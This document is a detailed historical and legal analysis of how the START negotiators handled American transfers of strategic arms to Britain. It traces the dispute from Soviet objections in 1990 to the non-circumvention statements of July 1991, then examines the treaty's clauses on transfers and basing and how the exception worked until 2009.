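At the same meeting Nazarkin raised the related issue of weapons on allied territory. He wanted all strategic arms left after the reductions to stay on their owners' national territory. Until the reductions were complete, he wanted each side to be able to observe them wherever the weapons were, and he thought the United States could arrange this with its host countries. He admitted that he had nothing new to offer and was raising the matter on instructions. When he returned to it the next morning, Burt answered that the American side saw no problem, according to the embassy's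 report of that session, *Telegram From the Embassy in Moscow to the Department of State* (1990).

Mikhail Gorbachev met Baker on 18 May. The published parts of the National Security Archive's *Record of conversation* (1990) do not mention Britain, but two of Gorbachev's complaints help to explain the Soviet position on Britain. He said that the United States was keeping air-launched and sea-launched cruise missiles, the weapons it was most intent on developing, out of strict limits or inspections. He also feared trouble getting the treaty through the Soviet legislature. "How can we convince the Supreme Soviet?" he asked about the cruise missile terms. He said there would be a scandal if the two sides signed a treaty and then failed to ratify it.

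The disagreement over Britain became clear on the last day of the visit, when Baker met Shevardnadze. Baker began by suggesting that they might have settled non-circumvention. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze agreed that most of the work was done, but he had serious doubts about the draft American statement on Britain because it would let the United States transfer to Britain every kind of strategic arm that the treaty covered. "Now we don't have an argument on Trident II," he said, "but we are concerned about everything else."

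Baker replied that the statement concerned only transfers under existing patterns of cooperation, and that the United States would not transform those patterns. Shevardnadze was not persuaded and suggested making the statement "more definitive". They agreed that the issue was still open.

Baker's reply did not answer Shevardnadze's objection. Shevardnadze had asked which weapons the pattern of cooperation included, and Baker had told him that the pattern would not change. Shevardnadze had some reason for concern, because the pattern had once included the promise of Skybolt, a missile for bombers. A later American government could have argued that supplying a new missile for British bombers would return to earlier practice and so would not transform the pattern.

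Transfers of air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) would also have been especially awkward for Moscow. START already counted American ALCMs at less than their full number, and any that the United States supplied for British bombers would not have counted at all.

### The summit and Hurd's letter

Bush and Gorbachev met in Washington at the end of May without settling the matter. Arnold Kanter, the senior director for arms control on the National Security Council staff, described the summit and its aftermath to Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, in *Memorandum From Arnold Kanter of the National Security Council Staff*. According to Kanter, the Americans argued at the summit that START could not constrain their cooperation with Britain. They added that there was no real problem, because the cooperation would not make Britain a nuclear superpower.

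This second argument was new and better than Baker's. Moscow had no good reason to worry about the missiles Britain received unless there were enough of them to matter. But the argument described what the United States expected to happen and did not limit what it could do.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for a working group at the summit records the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, as saying that Soviet experts had "great concerns" about Trident II. He compared its accuracy with that of the MX, a land-based American missile that he regarded as a first-strike weapon. Karpov was speaking about future limits on American forces, but Britain was buying the same missile. Moscow had accepted the British purchase despite these concerns, probably because it had no realistic chance of stopping a sale agreed eight years earlier.

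After the summit, the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, wrote directly to Shevardnadze. Kanter's paper does not date the letter, but Hurd must have written it between early June and mid-September 1990. He made clear how important cooperation with the United States was to Britain and assured Shevardnadze that Britain's future strategic forces would be relatively small.

The letter is probably the origin of an assurance that later became part of the START record. In July 1991 the United States endorsed a statement by Hurd that the British force would remain a minimum one, not comparable to American or Soviet forces. The endorsement does not mention a letter, but Hurd's statement matches Kanter's description of it, and Hurd had good reason to use the same language each time.

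Hurd gave an assurance that Washington could not, since only Britain could say how large its force would be. The assurance committed Britain to little. Hurd gave no number of missiles or warheads, and he did not say which American weapons Britain might ask for, so a small force could still have included cruise missiles.

### Moscow offers to accept all submarine missiles

Shortly before Kanter wrote his paper, Karpov met Reginald Bartholomew, the American under secretary of state, in Moscow. The Soviet negotiators then offered to accept future American cooperation with Britain if the two sides specifically limited it to SLBMs. Kanter understood this to permit a successor to Trident but prohibit other systems, such as nuclear ALCMs.

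This offer was a considerable retreat. In May the Politburo had wanted to know whether the cooperation went beyond the Trident sale, and Shevardnadze had objected to everything except Trident II. Now Moscow would allow Britain to replace Trident II with a better American missile, whose range and accuracy nobody could predict. The offer matched actual British-American cooperation quite closely, since Polaris and Trident were both submarine missiles.

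Washington nonetheless found the offer unacceptable, because American officials had told the British repeatedly since SALT II that the United States would accept no limits on the existing cooperation. Even a limit with no practical effect on Britain would have broken that promise.

### Kanter's four options

Kanter wrote for a meeting of senior officials on 19 September 1990. Shevardnadze was coming to the United States the following week, and Kanter thought the visit would probably determine whether START and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe could be completed that year. Another American paper in the State Department's collection, from shortly before the visit, contains a warning of a possible "now or never" situation. Kanter wanted the officials to decide in advance which terms they could accept and which would make them refuse to sign.

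Kanter thought no remaining START issue was likely to affect the strategic balance much, however the two sides settled it. The terms they had already agreed largely favoured the United States. Washington risked looking more eager for a treaty than a weakened Soviet Union if it gave way too often.

Kanter thought that the dispute over the American right to transfer strategic nuclear systems to Britain without limit could be a "treaty-stopper". The two sides disagreed strongly about the principle, although he thought it unlikely to have any practical effect, because Britain would not modernise its strategic forces beyond Trident during the life of the treaty. Burt and Nazarkin had agreed in April that the treaty would last fifteen years, with a possible extension of five.

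Both sides had reasons to hold out over something that might never happen. Moscow said that an open-ended exception would complicate ratification, and both Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had raised the matter with Baker. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, would strongly resist anything that looked like a limit on the existing pattern of cooperation. Kanter expected the British to reject the Soviet offer, and believed that merely asking for their view would damage their relationship with the United States. But he also saw that Thatcher had a strong interest in keeping British weapons from becoming the last obstacle to START.

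A paper attached to the memorandum listed four options:

1. The United States could keep its position and offer nothing.
2. It could offer a package in which it stopped asking for further limits on heavy Soviet missiles and Moscow accepted the American position on Britain.
3. It could declare that it had no plans, during the treaty's life, to transfer strategic arms to any other country beyond its existing obligations to Britain on SLBMs. Britain might add a statement that it had no plans to cooperate with the United States on strategic modernisation beyond SLBMs.
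4. It could agree to a binding limit on cooperation with Britain to SLBMs, which was the Soviet proposal.

Kanter recommended that the United States "hang tough", perhaps while conceding something elsewhere in an unspoken trade. He was also willing to consider the statements in the third option, which he called a "fig-leaf" for the Soviet side because they would give Moscow something to show its legislature. The statements would describe plans, which could change without breaking the treaty, so the United States would keep its right to supply anything. Kanter warned that Thatcher would dislike even these non-binding statements.

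Thatcher was expected to dislike the idea of a British statement about SLBMs, and she would have had reason to. The statement would not have been legally binding, but if Britain had later asked the United States for a cruise missile, the Soviet government could have quoted it, as could an American official who did not want to supply one. Britain had spent years trying to avoid depending on how the United States interpreted a treaty with the Soviet Union, and the statement would have given American officials another text to interpret.

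### The trade for heavy missiles

The proposed trade involved the SS-18, the heavy Soviet ICBM with ten warheads. Moscow had already agreed to halve its heavy missile force to 154 missiles with 1,540 warheads, and to ban new types and mobile versions. The United States also wanted to limit SS-18 flight tests to seven every three years, which would have made the missile harder to improve, but Soviet negotiators had refused.

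The United States would have given up little in this trade to secure a demand it was determined to win. A presidential directive already allowed it to settle for the agreed limits, and Kanter thought Moscow was very unlikely to accept anything like the limit on tests. Kanter still wanted a Soviet commitment not to increase the SS-18's launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the payload it could carry).

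Kanter suggested a second trade, over the total throw-weight of Soviet missiles. The United States wanted to cut this by 50 percent, and Moscow had offered 45 percent. Kanter would have accepted any figure in between if Moscow gave way on something important to the United States, such as non-circumvention.

Neither exchange seems to have taken place in this form. By early October Nazarkin was suggesting instead that Shevardnadze could accept a ceiling of 525 on the Backfire bomber if the Americans dropped their limit on SS-18 tests. In December Washington offered a throw-weight cut of 46 percent. In return, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990), it wanted Soviet agreement on the definition of a new type of missile and on two other technical rules. Neither proposal included Britain, so Moscow's eventual acceptance of the American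 position on Britain probably did not depend on a concession about heavy missiles or throw-weight.

### Burt's report of October 1990

Burt spent several hours with Nazarkin before a meeting between Baker and Shevardnadze on 3 October. According to Burt, in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, Nazarkin said that Shevardnadze wanted to close the issue of non-circumvention. The Soviet side still preferred an American statement, or a joint American and British one, but appeared willing to issue its own instead. This would declare that Moscow would consider it grounds for withdrawing from START if the United States expanded its cooperation with Britain beyond SLBMs.

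The Soviet preference resembled Kanter's third option. Washington could probably have settled the dispute with a statement of plans if necessary. Nazarkin's alternative removed that need, so the United States would not have to say anything about future weapons and nobody would have to ask Thatcher for a statement she did not want to give.

A Soviet statement of this kind would not have limited American transfers, and it would have added little to Moscow's rights, because START, like SALT II, already let each party withdraw if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. Through the statement, Moscow would have told Washington in advance what might lead to a Soviet withdrawal. Soviet ministers could also have cited it when their legislature asked what they had done about the British exception.

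Nazarkin thought that a settlement could also resolve the related questions of basing and inspection in third countries. He added that progress on issues such as non-circumvention would make Moscow willing to settle a separate dispute, about conventional ALCMs with multiple warheads, on the basis of a letter from Baker. Kanter had feared that the British question might stop the treaty, but Moscow was now using it to settle smaller disputes.

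### When the dispute ended

The dispute probably ended, in substance, between October and December 1990. Baker and Shevardnadze met again in Washington and Houston on 7–12 December, and on 19 December the State Department sent the delegation in Geneva instructions on the results. The instructions covered throw-weight, flight-test data, the B-1B bomber, early exhibitions of weapons and satellite communications for inspectors. They did not mention Britain or non-circumvention, although the American and Soviet governments were planning to sign START in February.

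This is weak evidence, because the instructions dealt with the results of particular meetings and other guidance went out separately. A better record of the Houston talks might have settled the question, but the State Department's *Chapter 6, June–December 1990* reports that no memoranda of the START conversations there were found.

The negotiators changed the wording after October. The Soviet statement of 29 July 1991, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991), still threatened withdrawal but no longer tied the threat to cooperation beyond SLBMs. The exchange of statements that day formally closed the matter, two days before Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty.

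### Which objections Washington met

The Soviet side raised several different objections in these talks, and it did better on some than on others.

| Soviet objection | American reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The United States might have similar arrangements with other allies. | It had none except with Britain. | Met in the American statement of July 1991. |
| British tests might prove an American missile with more warheads than START allowed. | Any missile launched from American soil would count as American. | Met for launches from land. British launches at sea stayed outside the treaty. |
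| Strategic arms might remain on allied territory, out of inspectors' reach. | In May 1990, that there was no problem. | Partly met. START banned foreign basing but gave no right to inspect allied territory. |
| Supplies to Britain might upset the strategic balance. | Britain would not become a nuclear superpower. | Answered by Hurd's assurance, which set no numbers. |
| Britain might receive strategic arms other than Trident II, or other than SLBMs. | The United States would accept no limit on the cooperation. | Not met. Moscow recorded its own warning instead. |

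The United States made binding promises about its own missiles and bases, but none about what Britain could receive. On transfers to Britain, Moscow first dropped its objection to a successor to Trident II and then its demand for an American promise about cruise missiles.

If Kanter was right about British plans, the lack of a limit did the Soviet Union little harm, because Britain was not going to ask for a cruise missile while the treaty lasted. If those plans changed, Moscow could object and threaten to withdraw, but the treaty would not prohibit the transfer.

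## What was signed in July 1991, clause by clause

START was more than 600 pages long when Bush and Gorbachev signed it, but fewer than two hundred words of it deal with supplying weapons to other countries. They are in Article XVI, which covers conflicting obligations, and in the First Agreed Statement, which bans transfers. Both have the same exception for existing patterns of cooperation, and neither mentions Britain or Trident. The two governments dealt with Britain in separate statements, exchanged two days before the signing, in which they disagreed about how much the exception protected.

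### Article XVI and its exception

In the U.S. State Department text, Article XVI has three sentences. The first bars each party from taking on "international obligations or undertakings" that would conflict with the treaty. The second commits the parties to resolving any ambiguities through consultations in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body START set up to handle compliance questions. The third exempts patterns of cooperation that already existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed.

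The American government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, calls the first two sentences redundant because they restate customary international law and the commission's existing duties. It adds that "undertakings" include informal arrangements between governments, so a party could not avoid the rule by leaving a promise to an ally unwritten.

The exception in Article XVI covers the whole pattern of cooperation that existed in 1991. A new contract between Britain and the United States in 1995, for example, would have been exempt as long as it belonged to that pattern. SALT II had a similar article without an exception, and a Soviet lawyer could have argued that every new missile contract with Britain was a new obligation, even if it came under the old Polaris agreement.

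### What the transfer ban covered

In the First Agreed Statement, which opens the annex of *Agreed Statements*, the parties agree not to transfer to third states any strategic offensive arms "subject to the limitations of the Treaty". The next sentence exempts existing patterns of cooperation from this ban and from Article XVI. The exception also appears in Article XVI, although the version in the annex would have been enough.

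The transfer ban is probably in an annex because the negotiators agreed on it late. They turned some late provisions into agreed statements instead of putting them in the other treaty documents, according to the American government's commentary on the annex, published by the Federation of American Scientists.

The statement does not define "transfer". The word is broad enough to cover a loan or gift as well as a sale, but it does not clearly cover parts or drawings. START's counting rules did cover some parts. If a country kept its mobile ICBMs in stages, an assembled first stage counted as a missile, so sending one abroad would have been a transfer.

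The parties never agreed on a definition of "strategic offensive arms". Instead, they listed the types of weapon that the treaty limited and defined them broadly enough to include modernised versions. The phrase "subject to the limitations of the Treaty" means that the transfer ban covers the weapons on that list.

Under these definitions, an SLBM was still an SLBM if it carried a non-nuclear warhead or none at all. Without the exception, the ban would therefore have covered the missiles that the United States supplied to Britain "less warheads".

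The transfer ban did not cover weapons outside the treaty. The United States had refused to let START limit aircraft based in Europe or on aircraft carriers. It also kept out nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles, and the two governments made only political declarations about their planned deployments of these missiles. The First Agreed Statement would therefore not have stopped the United States from selling sea-launched cruise missiles to Germany, although Moscow had tried hard in the 1970s to keep American cruise missile technology from reaching West Germany.

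Both sides accepted that START would apply to new kinds of nuclear arms comparable to those it limited, but they disagreed about new non-nuclear arms, which the United States considered exempt. The Second Agreed Statement lets either party raise the other's new weapon in the commission, but the other party does not have to delay deploying it while they talk. The transfer ban applies only to arms that the treaty limits, so whether it covers new non-nuclear arms is also uncertain.

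A party could not lower its count by giving missiles away. Under Article VII, an SLBM stayed subject to the treaty's limits until the party that had it made it inoperable. A literal reading would have kept a Trident II under START's limits even after Britain received it. But American negotiators had made clear that START did not apply to British forces, and Moscow signed the treaty knowing this.

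"Third states" are all countries other than the two parties, whether or not they are allies. The phrase leaves out international organisations and armed groups. According to a cable published by WikiLeaks, an American negotiator explained in 2009 that the word "states" was chosen because of the cooperation with Britain.

### Patterns that existed at signature

The exception covers patterns of cooperation, "including obligations", in the area of strategic offensive arms. The word "including" means that a pattern could also contain practices no agreement required, such as regularly replacing old missiles with new ones. The Soviet draft of May 1990 had exempted only obligations.

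The phrase "in the area of strategic offensive arms" is also broad, because it covers everything the treaty limited and not only submarine missiles. The exception sets no number of weapons and no expiry date. Other exceptions in the same annex are much more precise. One covers three Soviet Bison aircraft that carry oversized cargo, another covers 37 naval reconnaissance aircraft, and another lets two named Soviet storage sites stand closer to missile deployment areas than the treaty would otherwise allow. The exception for allies does not mention "Trident II" or "SLBMs" because the United States had refused to limit it to either.

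The last condition is that the pattern must have existed "at the time of signature", which was 31 July 1991. An arrangement made in 1992 would not have qualified, even though the treaty took effect only in 1994. The condition kept either country from adding new recipients.

The date does not settle what a recipient could get. Britain's cooperation with the United States clearly existed in July 1991, but it had already moved from one missile to another. The text can be read as protecting the relationship while letting its contents change, or as protecting only what the United States was supplying in July 1991. The statements of 29 July therefore became the main evidence of what the parties meant.

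### "Currently includes" and "currently consists of"

The delegations held their final session that morning at the Soviet mission in Geneva, after negotiating through the night. The chief negotiators were Yuri Nazarkin and Linton Brooks, who had succeeded Richard Burt on the American side. According to the State Department telegram on the session, they initialled the treaty and then exchanged statements, including one from each side on non-circumvention.

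The American statement, printed in *Joint Statements* (1991), limits the exception to Britain, the only country with which the United States had an existing pattern of cooperation involving transfers of the arms that START limited. It defines that pattern as the help the United States had given for many years to "maintain and modernize" the British deterrent, and says that the pattern "currently includes" an agreement to sell Britain the Trident II weapons system.

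The Soviet statement takes note of the American one but changes it. According to the Soviet version, the American side had said that the pattern of cooperation "currently consists of" providing Britain with Trident II missiles, but the Americans had not said that. The Soviet statement also omits the sentence about maintaining and modernising the British deterrent, and it refers to missiles instead of a weapons system.

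The Soviet threat of withdrawal applied if the United States were to "alter its existing pattern of cooperation". Supplying any other weapon would alter that pattern if the Trident II sale was the whole of it, but not necessarily if the sale was only one part.

Both sides must have noticed the difference. According to the American government's commentary on the statements, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments negotiated and agreed on statements of this type before exchanging them. The Americans therefore probably knew that Moscow would describe their position too narrowly and decided not to object. This small concession gave the Soviet negotiators a sentence they could show to their legislature and left the treaty's exception unchanged.

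Both statements use the word "currently". The American commentary on the treaty text relies heavily on it, arguing that Moscow acknowledged the pattern's contents could change when it accepted that the pattern "currently" consisted of Trident II. The commentary concludes that both parties understood the pattern to mean maintaining an independent British deterrent, rather than any particular weapon or category of weapon.

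The first step in this argument is reasonable, since people do not usually say what something currently consists of unless they think it might change. But the conclusion goes too far, because Moscow never accepted the American definition of the pattern in its statement. A Soviet lawyer could also have read "currently" as a reference to the date of signature, since the exception covered only patterns that existed then. The statements show that Moscow knew the American definition and signed without rejecting it, but not that Moscow agreed with it.

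### Why the statements quoted Hurd

Both statements quote Douglas Hurd's assurance that the British force would "remain a minimum one in no way comparable" to those of the Soviet Union and the United States. The United States endorses this assurance in its statement, and the Soviet Union takes that endorsement into account in its own.

According to the American commentary, the United States included the quotation in deference to Soviet concerns that START did not limit British forces and that the United States could help to modernise them without restriction. Washington would not limit the types of weapon it could supply, so an assurance about the size of the British force was the best Moscow could get. The assurance also addressed a real danger, since several hundred extra missiles in Britain would matter much more to Moscow than a few dozen.

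British policy already used the word "minimum". On 27 June 1991 the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that Trident would provide the "minimum capability necessary" for an effective deterrent, according to Hansard (1991). He repeated that British forces would stay outside the agreement. He said Britain would consider how it might contribute to arms control if the United States and the Soviet Union made further substantial cuts and missile defences had not improved significantly.

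Major's second condition shows why "minimum" was not a fixed number. The smallest force that could deter Moscow depended on how many missiles could get past Soviet defences, so if those defences improved, Britain could enlarge its force and still call it a minimum one. The comparison with American and Soviet forces was a firmer limit, but still a loose one, because START allowed each side several thousand warheads. Hurd's assurance also only stated British policy. By endorsing it, the United States did not promise to stop supplying missiles if Britain changed that policy.

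### What the Soviet threat added

The Soviet statement ends with a warning that Moscow would consider its supreme interests in jeopardy if the United States altered the pattern of cooperation so that "the terms and purposes" of START "would be circumvented and the strategic balance altered". Moscow would then consider itself entitled to withdraw from the treaty under Article XVII.

Article XVII already gave Moscow the right to withdraw. Each party decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy, and need only give six months' notice and an explanation. The American government could have called a Soviet withdrawal unjustified but could not have stopped it.

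The threat was also mild, because both of its conditions had to be met. A new kind of American missile for Britain might alter the pattern and, in the Soviet view, circumvent the treaty. But if Britain received only a few, Moscow would have struggled to show that they altered the strategic balance. In October 1990 Nazarkin had described a simpler threat, under which any expansion beyond SLBMs would have been grounds for withdrawal.

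The warning was still of some use, because the United States did not dispute it in its own statement. A few weeks earlier, on 13 June, Moscow had given a similar warning that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would justify leaving START, and the United States had replied that such claims had no legal or military foundation. Its silence about Britain did not amount to agreement, but it left a future Soviet government with one less objection to answer.

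START has no general article against circumvention. The Soviet warning therefore partly restored the idea behind Article XII of SALT II, but Moscow could use it only as a reason for leaving the treaty, not to accuse the United States of a violation.

### The Soviet Union's empty list

The exception applied equally to both parties, so the Soviet Union could in principle have claimed its own patterns of cooperation. It confirmed in a statement dated 31 July that it had no "existing commitments or patterns of cooperation" that included transfers of arms limited by START. The Soviet delegation had accidentally left this statement out of the final session, and the foreign ministry did not hand it over until September.

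The delay did not matter, because the statement described the situation on the day of signature. The statement meant that the Soviet Union had nothing to exempt, so it could not later have offered missiles to an old ally and claimed to be continuing an existing relationship. The American commentary concludes that Article XVI also prohibited the Soviet Union from starting such a relationship.

The American statement had the same effect for every ally except Britain. Together, the two statements narrowed an exception for "any patterns of cooperation" to the one between the United States and Britain. This was a gain for Moscow, which had asked in 1990 whether the United States had similar arrangements with other countries.

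### The legal rank of each text

The American commentary distinguishes between legal and political commitments. Breaking a legal commitment violates international law, and the other party can enforce its rights under that law. International law does not govern political commitments, so the other party can respond to a breach only politically. The documents relevant to transfers and basing range from treaty law to a third country's description of its own policy.

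| Text | Force | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Articles V, XVI and XVII | Legally binding. Changes required an amendment and ratification. | Basing, conflicting obligations and withdrawal |
| First and Eighth Agreed Statements | The same as the articles | The transfer ban and its exception, and the details of the basing ban |
| American and Soviet non-circumvention statements of 29 July | Not part of the treaty, but evidence of what the parties intended | Cooperation with Britain, and the Soviet warning |
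| Soviet statement of 31 July | Not part of the treaty, but a formal record of fact | The absence of Soviet patterns of cooperation |
| Letters between the foreign ministers | Politically binding at most | American submarines in Scotland |
| Hurd's assurance | A statement of British policy, which the United States endorsed | The size of the British force |

START's agreed statements are part of the treaty and needed the US Senate's consent. They are easy to confuse with its twelve joint statements, none of which concerns Britain. The joint statements are lower-ranking interpretations that the two governments negotiated but kept outside the treaty, and the Senate received them only for information.

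The status of the two non-circumvention statements is less clear. The American commentary treats them as functionally equivalent to a joint statement, which would make them evidence of a shared intention. The State Department telegram lists them as "reciprocal" statements and records that the chief negotiators agreed to put all the statements in the negotiating record as "reflecting the positions of the sides".

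Both descriptions are partly right. The two statements agree that Britain was the only American partner and that the exception covered Trident II, so they are good evidence of what both parties meant on these points. But they describe the pattern differently, so they cannot show a shared understanding of everything it included. On this point they would fit better in the commentary's separate group of statements that record opposing positions.

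The governments could have given their understanding about Britain more force. At the end of July, the heads of delegation signed seven legally binding letters on subjects such as the yearly elimination of Soviet heavy missile launchers and the conversion of launch control centres. A similar letter could have defined the pattern of cooperation, but the two sides would have had to agree on a definition first.

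### Basing weapons abroad

Article V forbids each party to base arms limited by START outside its national territory. American territory includes Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands. The Eighth Agreed Statement adds that a party must keep its strategic arms at permanent bases listed in the treaty. It also protects normal military movement, so submarines can visit foreign ports and aircraft can fly abroad.

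Heavy bombers got more freedom. A party could station them abroad temporarily for purposes "not inconsistent with the Treaty", which according to the American commentary could include conventional operations against a third state. Two thresholds applied:

- If bombers stayed abroad for more than 30 days at a time, their owner had to inform the other party before the 30 days were over.
- If a party had more than 30 bombers abroad at once, it had to inform the other party within 48 hours.

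The parties could exceed these thresholds if they gave notice. The United States, for example, could have kept forty bombers in Britain for two months if it had told Moscow in time. The statement does not define "temporary", so a very long stay could have led to a dispute. The parties would then have had to discuss it and, if necessary, provide information. They did "not rule out" visits to the site, but neither had a right to demand one.

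START had a stricter rule for bombers at the end of a crisis. Article XIV allowed a party to disperse its strategic forces and suspend inspections while it did so. The party could not declare the dispersal over until its bombers had returned to national territory, unless it consulted the other party about keeping some abroad. According to the American commentary, the negotiators added this rule to reassure Moscow that American bombers would not stay close to Soviet territory.

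The Soviet Union considered the American submarine operations at Holy Loch in Scotland to be basing, but the United States did not. For almost thirty years, American ballistic missile submarines had operated from there for long periods while keeping their permanent bases in the United States. The American commentary on the ministers' letters, *Article-by-Article Analysis of Certain Correspondence Related to the Treaty*, explains that the dispute ended because the United States decided to leave Holy Loch anyway. Its newer submarines did not need a support ship abroad.

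In a letter of 31 July, Baker promised that the submarines would leave within five months of the treaty's entry into force and that the United States would not set up a similar arrangement later. Alexander Bessmertnykh, who had replaced Shevardnadze as Soviet foreign minister, gave a matching assurance about Soviet submarines. These were political commitments that did not require either government to change its view of what basing meant.

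The exception for patterns of cooperation does not apply to the basing ban. The United States could supply Trident II missiles for British submarines, but it could not base its own Trident submarines in Britain.

### Five possible transfers

Both sides considered the supply of Trident II missiles to Britain lawful. The transfer ban would otherwise have covered the Trident II, an SLBM that START limits, but its supply to Britain was part of a pattern of cooperation that existed at signature. Both statements of 29 July mention it. START did not limit how many missiles Britain could receive, and the United States only had to notify Moscow of the transfers. If Britain had bought several hundred more, Moscow could have complained that the British force was no longer a minimum one and might have altered the strategic balance. It could then have threatened to withdraw, but it could not have shown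 that the sale violated the treaty.

The United States held that it could lawfully supply Britain with a successor to Trident II, because modernising the British force was part of the existing pattern of cooperation. History supports this position. The National Security Archive describes American support for the British force since the 1960s, first with Polaris and later with Trident II. By 1991, replacing one American submarine missile with another was an established part of the relationship.

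The Soviet statement suggests a different answer. If the pattern consisted of supplying Trident II, a new missile would alter it. But the American answer is much stronger. Moscow had offered in 1990 to accept future SLBMs for Britain, so this would have been a weak position for it to take. Even under the Soviet statement, a successor to Trident II would have justified withdrawal only if it circumvented the treaty and changed the strategic balance.

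**Nuclear ALCMs for Britain.** START treated an ALCM as long-range if it could fly more than 600 kilometres. The transfer ban did not cover nuclear ALCMs with a shorter range, so the United States could have supplied them to any ally. START had no separate ceiling on the number of long-range nuclear ALCMs, but it limited how many each bomber could carry and where a party could keep them. Both sides discussed long-range nuclear ALCMs as weapons that the transfer ban would cover without an exception.

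These rules could also have applied to sales of some non-nuclear cruise missiles. START treated every long-range ALCM as nuclear if a heavy bomber had launched it in a flight test by the end of 1988. A later type was exempt if it was non-nuclear and inspectors could tell it apart from nuclear ones.

The United States would have said that it could supply long-range nuclear ALCMs, because the pattern was one of maintaining the British deterrent, whatever the type of weapon. The Soviet Union would have answered that the pattern consisted of SLBMs and that the United States was not supplying Britain with ALCMs in July 1991. The United States had promised Britain an air-launched missile, Skybolt, but cancelled it in 1962.

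This is the closest of the five cases. The Soviet Union had a fair argument from the word "existing", because a first delivery of cruise missiles is hard to describe as continuing a supply of submarine missiles. But the exception covered strategic offensive arms in general, and Moscow had tried and failed to limit it to SLBMs. It signed the treaty after the United States had told it in writing that the pattern meant maintaining and modernising the British force. The American reading is therefore better, though not certain. The two governments could have discussed the sale in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, but neither could have imposed its reading on the other.

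Both sides would have considered it a violation for the United States to transfer Trident II to any ally except Britain. A sale to Germany, for example, would have given a third state a weapon limited by the treaty. No existing pattern of cooperation would have exempted the sale, because the United States had declared that it had such a pattern only with Britain. Article XVI would also have prohibited an agreement to sell the missile later.

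Sending the missiles to Germany through Britain would have been more complicated. Britain was not a party to START and had made no promise under it about passing missiles on. But the exception covered cooperation between two countries, "a Party and a third State". If the United States had delivered missiles to Britain knowing that they would go to Germany, Moscow could have argued that Germany was the real recipient and that the exception did not apply. Moscow would have found it harder to challenge American help for Germany to design and build its own missile, because the First Agreed Statement did not mention technical assistance.

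If the Soviet Union had sold an ICBM to another country, both sides would have considered it a violation. The Soviet Union could not have relied on the exception, because it had stated that it had no existing patterns of cooperation. Removing the warhead would not have made the sale lawful. Neither would selling the missile as a rocket for launching satellites, since under START, an ICBM used to launch satellites was still an ICBM. The Soviet Union could still supply shorter-range missiles that START did not limit.

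## The exception in use, 1991 to 2009

Britain's first Trident submarine began patrolling in December 1994, the month START entered into force. The fourth and last began in February 2001, according to a UK government factsheet. The treaty expired in December 2009, so Britain brought its whole Trident force into service while the exception applied.

### What the Senate approved in 1992

The US Senate consented to START on 1 October 1992 by 93 votes to 6. The text it approved included the transfer ban and the exception.

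The American government had sent senators its commentary along with the treaty. In the passage on the First Agreed Statement, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the government said its negotiators had refused any START constraint on cooperation with Britain, and described the Trident II sale and the support that came with it. It gave no figure for the missiles Britain would receive, so the Senate approved an exception of unspecified size. But the administration had been open about its broad reading of the exception. A later president who wanted to limit the exception to Trident II would have had to explain why the administration had told senators something different.

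By then the treaty had five parties, because the Soviet Union had dissolved. The U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*, a collection of texts from the treaty's compliance commission, lists them in 1992 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Unlike Britain, which remained a third state, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were parties, so they could send Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia without breaking the transfer ban.

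### One missile from Georgia to Scotland and back

A Trident II came under START when it first left the factory. It then travelled to Kings Bay, the US Navy's submarine base in Georgia, for storage. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* required the United States to report this journey to Moscow within 48 hours of the missile's arrival.

The missile was "non-deployed" while in storage, and START set no ceiling on non-deployed SLBMs, as the American legal analysis *START I* notes. The ceilings on delivery vehicles and warheads applied only to deployed weapons, and the treaty counted a submarine's missiles by its launch tubes. An American Trident submarine with 24 tubes counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads each, or 192 warheads, from the day it was launched, even if some tubes were empty.

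If the US Navy had taken a missile out of one of those tubes, stored it and later issued it to a British submarine, the American submarine would still have counted as 24 missiles and 192 warheads, because START counted a removed missile as if it were still in its tube. The United States therefore could not reduce its count under the ceilings by supplying Britain, and the missiles it supplied came from a stock that had no ceiling.

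When a British submarine collected missiles at Kings Bay, paragraph 8 of Section I of the protocol required the United States to notify Moscow within 48 hours after the transfer, giving the number and type of items, the date and the place.

Because the notice came afterwards, Moscow had no chance to object before the submarine sailed. The negotiators could have required advance notice, as they did elsewhere. For example, a party had to give 30 days' notice before reducing the number of warheads attributed to the missiles at a base. The notice also did not have to include the submarine's name or the total number of missiles Britain now had.

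The notice requirement in paragraph 8 also did not cover everything that the United States sent. According to the American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, "items" meant those listed in the treaty's data memorandum, which recorded the parties' weapons and their locations. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on transfer* lists re-entry vehicles and fire-control equipment among American exports for the British force. Paragraph 8 probably did not apply to these, so Moscow could have received a full set of notices and still known little about much of the cooperation.

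The submarine took its missiles to Scotland, where Britain fitted its own warheads. From then on START did not count the missiles, and nobody had to report where they were. When one came back to Kings Bay for servicing, the United States had to send another notice, because paragraph 8 covered transfers "to or from" a third state. The missile rejoined the American stock and could next go to sea on an American submarine, in one of the tubes that START counted.

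### Who owned the missiles

Britain's missile contracts were written as sales but worked as leases. FAS's *Trident-II D-5*, a 2006 page on the British force, states that Britain "has title to 58 missiles but does not own them".

The arrangement makes more sense as a claim on a shared stock. Britain paid for the right to draw a certain number of missiles but had no right to particular ones.

START's ceilings did not depend on ownership, but ownership could have affected the timing of the notices. If "transfer" had meant a change of title, the United States might have had to report a transfer when Britain paid, even if the missile stayed in Georgia for years. It would not have had to report a missile that came back for servicing, since Britain kept its claim to a replacement. The protocol required the location of each transfer and covered missiles returning from a third state, so "transfer"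 almost certainly meant the physical handover.

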